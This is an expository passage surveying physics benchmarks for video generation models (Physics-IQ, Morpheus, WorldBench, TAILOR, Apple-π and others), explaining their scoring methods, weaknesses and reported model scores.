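Many of the tests described so far require access to a model's latent states, control over its training data, or a copy to fine-tune. Outsiders have none of these for the best-known commercial video generators. They can only supply an input and examine the video that comes back. Physics benchmarks turn this into a standard test. The tester supplies a starting image or short clip, usually with a text description, the model generates the next few seconds, and a scoring procedure rates the result. (Some benchmarks supply only text.)

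The benchmarks differ most in how they score videos. Some compare the generated video with a filmed or simulated outcome, some track the objects and check whether their motion obeys a physical equation, and some rely on the judgement of people or a vision-language model. Each method can reject correct physics or accept wrong physics, for different reasons.

### Comparison with a filmed outcome

In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a benchmark that compares generated videos with real footage. They staged 66 experiments in mechanics, fluids, optics, heat and magnetism, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. They filmed each one twice from three angles, producing 396 eight-second clips. A model receives the first three seconds of a clip, or only the last frame of that segment if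 it accepts a single image, and generates the next five seconds. The accompanying caption describes the setup but not the outcome.

Three of the four measures compare where, when and how much the picture changes. They use *intersection over union* (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. If a real ball's path and a generated ball's path each cover 600 pixels and share 400 of them, the IoU is 400/800, or 0.5. A generated ball that follows exactly the right path but lags by more than its own width scores well on where the motion happens but almost zero on when it happens. The fourth measure is the mean squared pixel error.

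Real experiments never repeat exactly, so even a perfect model would not reach an IoU of 1. Two takes of the same experiment averaged an IoU of 0.678 for location and 0.535 for location and timing together. The final score is scaled so that the agreement between two real takes equals 100. The original study tested eight models, all now obsolete. The best, VideoPoet, scored 29.5 when given several frames and 20.3 when given one. OpenAI's first Sora model came last, with 10.0.

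Motamed and colleagues measured visual realism separately. They showed Gemini 1.5 Pro pairs of videos of the same scene, one real and one generated, and asked which was generated. Chance accuracy is 50%. Gemini identified Sora's videos 55.6% of the time, Runway Gen 3's 74.8% of the time, and those of one version of Lumiere 86.9% of the time. Sora's videos were the most realistic by this measure, but Sora had the lowest physics score. In one Runway clip, each frame looked convincing, but when a burning match touched water, a candle appeared from nowhere and caught fire.

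These results show that a video can look real and be physically wrong. They are weaker evidence that realism and physical accuracy are unrelated. The correlation was not significant, but eight models are too few to rule out a moderate one. Part of Sora's low score also comes from its tendency to cut to a new shot despite instructions to keep the camera still, which the measures penalise as heavily as a wrong trajectory.

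### How much of the score reflects physics?

In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) checked the Physics-IQ benchmark for flaws. Of its 198 test clips, 69 had unclear prompts. One said that a ball rolls towards a rubber duck but didn't indicate its speed, so nobody could have predicted whether it would reach the duck. In 59 clips, something other than the physical effect, such as moving apparatus, changed the picture. The researchers rewrote the prompts, masked the irrelevant changes and scored each clip separately so that all counted equally.

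| Model | Original benchmark | Verified benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 (April 2026) | 12.7 | 26.5 |

The order changed for 4 of the 15 pairs of models. Sora 2 gained the most because the new prompts reduced its unwanted camera movement. With the original scoring, the new prompts alone raised its score from 12.7 to 25.3. Masking the irrelevant changes lowered every model's score, and Wan 2.2's the most, so some of its original lead came from matching details irrelevant to the experiment.

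Scores can also vary with the test date. A single run of Sora 2 on the original benchmark scored 42.8 in October 2025, shortly after the model's release, but the same prompts scored 13.5 in December and 12.7 in April 2026. A commercial model's score therefore reflects the service on the day of the test, which makes such results hard to reproduce.

By mid-2026, the highest reported score on the original Physics-IQ benchmark was 62.6. Developers now also use Physics-IQ to guide work on new models, so its flaws matter more. A developer could raise the score by keeping the camera steadier in generated videos, without improving the model's physics.

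### Equations applied to tracked objects

A generated ball can also miss the filmed path without breaking any physical law, because a single frame doesn't show its speed and many arcs are possible. *Evaluating Newtonian Mechanics in Video Generative Models with Real Physical Systems* (Tragoudaras, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing pairs of real recordings of the same kind of event with slightly different starting conditions. Even these real recordings scored near zero against each other, with an IoU for location and timing of 0.010 for thrown objects and 0.021 for collisions. The test is harsher than Physics-IQ's own protocol, which compares takes with matching starting conditions. But a model given one frame faces a similar problem, because it can't determine the exact starting conditions.

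Their benchmark, Morpheus, contains about 130 filmed experiments with falling, thrown, sliding, rolling, colliding and swinging objects. It checks each generated video against the laws that govern the event:

1. Software outlines each object in every frame and takes the centre of the outline as its position.
2. Automatic filters discard videos in which an object disappears, the number of objects changes or almost nothing moves.
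3. For the *dynamical score*, a small neural network fits the tracked positions under a penalty for breaking the equation of motion. If no lawful path fits the positions well, the score is low.
4. For the *invariance score*, the researchers calculate quantities that should stay constant. For a falling ball, one of them is the energy per unit of mass, ½v² + gy, where v is the speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and y the height.

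The filter for motionless videos is necessary because a ball hanging in mid-air also has constant energy. The filters discarded more than 45% of the videos from PyramidalFlow and LTX-Video because they were still or otherwise unusable. Google's Veo 3 and Kling's fast model rarely produced still scenes, but they duplicated or lost objects.

Real videos scored 0.96 to 0.99 on the dynamical score and at least 0.90 on the invariance score, and the filters discarded none of them. The best model, a version of Wan 2.1 given both the first and last frames, reached a combined score of 0.66. It only had to fill in the motion between two true states. Cosmos-Predict2, which had to predict the ending, scored 0.59 when given several frames and 0.50 when given one. The scores agreed fairly well with the average ratings of three people on 42 videos (rank correlation 0.71).

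The method can accept the wrong physics. Its dynamical score doesn't depend on the scale of the scene, so it tests the form of the equation but not its constants. A video of a ball falling in an ordinary kitchen could score well even if the ball fell at the rate set by the moon's gravity, as long as its acceleration was constant.

### Measuring the constants

*WorldBench* (Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures physical constants, and each of its tests isolates one concept. One part of the benchmark has 469 clips covering motion, support, hidden objects and perspective. It scores the overlap between generated and true objects (intersection over union, or IoU), and these scores had a correlation of 0.85 with people's ratings of motion quality.

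In the other part, the model continues a clip of a dropped or thrown object, a steel block sliding down a ramp, or a steel ball sinking through a liquid. A checkerboard in the background of the filmed scenes gives the scale, so the researchers can convert pixels into metres and calculate gravity, friction or viscosity from the motion. For real free falls, their procedure gave a value for gravity of 9.78 m/s², compared with the true value of 9.81.

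The table shows estimates for some of the models on simulated scenes, in m/s². The figure after each average is the standard deviation. Cosmos received a short clip, and the others received a single image.

| Model | Dropped object | Thrown object |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 9.81 | 9.81 |
| Cosmos 2.5 | 10.5 ± 3.9 | 12.5 ± 3.3 |
| Kling 3.0 | 5.8 ± 2.6 | 4.6 ± 3.7 |
| Runway Gen-4.5 | 1.2 ± 1.2 | 3.1 ± 2.6 |
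| Wan 2.2 | 1.2 ± 2.6 | 0.1 ± 1.0 |
| LTX-2.0 | 0.6 ± 0.3 | 2.8 ± 2.4 |

The paths usually looked right, with straight drops and smooth arcs, but the accelerations were wrong. Cosmos 2.5's average for dropped objects is close to the truth only because its errors cancel. Its standard deviation is 3.9, so gravity varies greatly from clip to clip. Some models also performed differently on real and simulated drops, although Upadhyay and colleagues report that models did about equally well on both kinds of scene. Cosmos 2.5 averaged 4.8 on real drops, less than half its simulated figure, while the smaller version of Cosmos 2 went from 4.3 on simulated drops to 8.9 on real ones.

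A correct fall played 2.8 times too slowly would also have a measured acceleration of 1.2 m/s², so a very low value doesn't necessarily mean that a model has learned falling incorrectly. A single image doesn't determine the playback speed. The videos are just as unusable for training a robot in either case.

For friction, most models made rubber grip more than plastic. For viscosity, they hardly distinguished glycerine, corn syrup and honey, and they tended to make extreme materials behave more like average ones. This resembles the preference for common outcomes in the TailWorld tests.

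### Ratios instead of metres

A benchmark can avoid both calibration and reference footage by testing a relation between two objects in the same video. If one ball falls from four times the height of another, it should take twice as long to land, regardless of camera distance or playback speed. *Principia* (2026) uses more than 500 real scenes across eight phenomena in Newtonian mechanics, and each scene has two objects whose motions must be related in a fixed way.

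*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu et al., 2026) extends the idea to optics, fluids, melting, electromagnetism and surface tension. For example, an object thrown at 45° should rise to a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels before it returns to its launch height. Two pendulums of the same length should swing in step even if their weights differ. A rolling ball's speed should equal its rate of rotation times its radius. A video with the wrong gravity can satisfy all three, so these tests complement WorldBench's.

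How a benchmark converts error to points also affects what its scores mean. In most tests the score is 1/(1 + |e|/a), where e is the relative error and a is a tolerance. Suppose one pendulum is four times as long as another, so its period should be twice as long. A model that ignores length and gives both the same period has an error of 0.75. With the benchmark's tolerance of 0.2, it still gets 0.21 on that measure. A low score is therefore not always evidence of partial success.

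### Judgement by people or a vision-language model

Human or automatic judges can assess almost any event, including those with no simple equation or trackable object. In *PhyWorldBench*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used people and a multimodal language model to judge the output of ten text-to-video models on 1,050 prompts. The prompts range from simple motion to interactions between rigid bodies and the movement of people and animals. An earlier version (2025) covered twelve models and 12,600 videos, and set a separate standard for each prompt. Prompts in the benchmark's "Anti-Physics" category ask for something impossible. A model that can only reproduce familiar footage should fail them, but success mainly shows that a model can follow instructions, because the real world doesn't determine how an impossible event should continue.

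Automatic judges make serious mistakes. Tragoudaras and colleagues gave their real recordings to VideoPhy-2's judge, a vision-language model trained to assess physical common sense. Only 23.6% of the real videos passed its joint test, compared with 13.9% of the generated ones. The judge failed every real video of a thrown object, a bouncing ball or a collision. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) found that vision-language models asked to estimate physical quantities from video relied more on remembered facts about the world than on the video itself. A judge that does this may approve a typical-looking fall without checking its speed.

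Human ratings are a better reference, but an imprecise one. When Gao and colleagues compared pairs of videos of the same task, two sets of human ratings agreed on the order in 56.6% of pairs, with ties allowed. The benchmark's own measurements agreed with the human order in 51.6% of pairs, and a vision-language model that scored the videos directly agreed in 43.4%. Human ratings also miss errors that only a measurement would reveal, such as gravity at two thirds of its true strength.

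### Unusual and impossible tools

*TAILOR* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can predict events that rarely appear in video. It has 80 tasks, such as driving in a nail, each with a usual tool, two unusual tools that would work and two that could not. For example, a coin can turn a screw, but a sponge can't cut a carrot. Each prompt comes in a *predictive* version, which asks what will happen, and a *descriptive* version, which states the outcome and asks the model to show it.

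The table shows the percentage of checks on the interaction and its outcome that each video model passed, first according to an automatic judge (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and then according to people.

| Model and prompt | Usual tool | Unusual tool | Impossible tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2, predictive | 63 / 72 | 40 / 49 | 36 / 45 |
| Sora 2, descriptive | 64 / 70 | 38 / 46 | 37 / 47 |
| Veo 3.1, predictive | 61 / 80 | 48 / 47 | 34 / 42 |
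| Veo, descriptive | 63 / 79 | 46 / 45 | 35 / 44 |

Both models did much worse with unusual tools, although the physics is no harder. In one failure, a book struck a nail as a rigid object, then went soft in mid-swing. Li and colleagues interpret the drop as weak understanding of what objects can do, and not merely poor drawing. Their own figures make this less clear, because a separate measure of whether the video contains the right objects, with the right properties in a sensible arrangement, fell just as much. If a model doesn't draw a sponge properly, its video can't show what a sponge would do. For Sora 2 with predictive prompts, the automatic score on the object measure dropped from 66% with usual tools to 39% with impossible ones.

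### One law or several

*Apple-π* writes the relevant quantities, such as mass and starting velocity, onto the first frame to remove ambiguity. Its 400 cases consist of 243 simulations, 121 laboratory recordings and 36 clips from the internet. Models must read the quantities, mark the objects, choose the right formula, draw the scene at a given time and generate the full motion. The table gives the five video models' scores out of 1. The single-law column is the simple average of the benchmark's three groups: gravity, momentum, and objects at rest or in steady motion.

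| Model | All tasks | Single law | Several laws | Simulated | Real | Full motion only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 0.473 | 0.485 | 0.389 | 0.487 | 0.459 | 0.315 |
| VBVR-Wan2.2 | 0.373 | 0.394 | 0.387 | 0.394 | 0.352 | 0.201 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.313 | 0.341 | 0.235 | 0.356 | 0.270 | 0.160 |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.267 | 0.288 | 0.200 | 0.310 | 0.224 | 0.149 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 0.177 | 0.202 | 0.183 | 0.208 | 0.146 | 0.155 |

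Scores dropped when going from one law to several, by between 0.007 for VBVR-Wan2.2, a version of Wan 2.2 with extra training on reasoning in video, and 0.106 for Veo 3.1. All five models did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones. The overall score mixes physics with reading and writing. For example, VBVR-Wan2.2 scored 0.923 at copying the numbers in the picture but 0.001 at choosing the formula. The last column is therefore the most relevant to whether a model can predict.

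The image generators GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 scored about 0.70 overall, far above any video model, mainly because they did well at reading the scene and choosing formulas. They were much worse at showing the full motion, which they drew as a few separate frames, and scored about 0.41 on that part.

### Where the models stood in October 2026

In the most recent comparison, dated October 7, 2026, Gao and colleagues tested eight models on 40 tasks, with four videos per model for each task. A vision-language model first checks that the necessary objects and events are visible. This consistency check counts for 15% of a video's score. Physical measurements count for the other 85%, but only if the video passes the check.

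Seedance 2.5 led with 57.8 out of 100, followed by MiniMax H3 (54.9) and Cosmos 3 Super (42.5). VBVR-Wan2.2 (37.8), Wan 2.2 (35.7), LingBot-Video (32.3) and HunyuanVideo-1.5 (32.0) were next, and CogVideoX1.5 was last with 18.8. The models that also appear in *Apple-π* rank in the same order there, counting Seedance 2.0 and 2.5 as one family. But on the verified Physics-IQ, HunyuanVideo-1.5 was slightly ahead of Wan 2.2.

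The averages hide large differences between tasks.

| Task | Seedance 2.5 | MiniMax H3 | Cosmos 3 Super |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water levels in connected vessels | 97.0 | 98.2 | 97.7 |
| Charged spheres pushing apart | 98.3 | 97.2 | 15.0 |
| Reflection of light | 96.2 | 49.8 | 0.0 |
| Pendulums with different weights | 80.4 | 72.6 | 68.2 |
| Free fall | 29.5 | 25.8 | 34.5 |
| Collision of equal masses | 25.4 | 26.1 | 14.5 |
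| Melting ice that contains a stone | 15.0 | 0.0 | 3.8 |

Free fall is the most telling result because falling objects are among the most common events in video. Every free-fall video from all eight models passed the consistency check, yet the average score was 26.6. Since the check itself contributed 12 to 15 points, the physical measurements alone averaged only about 14 to 17 out of 100. The measurements averaged 97.5 on simulated reference videos with correct physics, so a high score is possible. Some of the shortfall may be measurement error, though, because generated videos with realistic texture and lighting are harder to track than clean animations.

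Some of the easiest tasks show stable arrangements, such as a hanging chain or water at rest, where a model may need to do little more than keep the picture unchanged. On the hardest tasks, 56.9% of videos passed the consistency check, compared with 89.4% on the easy ones.

### What would a high score show?

No model is close to the maximum overall score on these benchmarks, but scores on some individual tasks already exceed 95. Those scores are open to the same objections as a high overall score would be.

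Test clips may resemble footage in the training data. Physics-IQ, Morpheus and WorldBench reduce this risk with newly filmed experiments. Morpheus also restyles its recordings to show the same motion with different objects and surroundings, and Gao and colleagues use newly generated starting images. These precautions weaken once a benchmark is public, because later models may have trained on its clips. New objects also don't make the motion new, so a model that copies the most similar training example, as Kang and colleagues' models did, could still pass.

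A model can also imitate a familiar event without having learned any general rule. *TAILOR* guards against this most directly, since it uses unusual tools and a model can't rely on an object's normal use. Physics-IQ does the same for a chain reaction by placing a duck among the dominoes. WorldBench's measurements detect a different kind of imitation, in which the path looks typical but the acceleration is wrong. In its tests, models handled a ball rolling down a ramp well but had more trouble when a block stood at the bottom. Upadhyay and colleagues think this is because obstructed ramps are rarer in training videos.

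Finally, the prompt may give away the answer. Physics-IQ's captions leave out the outcome, and in the verified version each prompt should state everything needed to predict the outcome without revealing it. *TAILOR* compares prompts that state the outcome with prompts that don't. Stating it barely changed the video models' scores, so they seem unable to depict tool use as well as unable to predict its results.

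Other benchmarks' prompts may give away more of the answer. Gao and colleagues' prompts describe both how an experiment begins and how it unfolds. In Morpheus, a language model expands the prompt before some tests. The longer prompts raised Cosmos-Predict2's score by 28% when it received a single frame, and lowered some other models' scores by up to 34%. If the language model predicts that a ball will bounce and writes this into the prompt, the video model only has to illustrate it, so a high score is evidence about the two models together.
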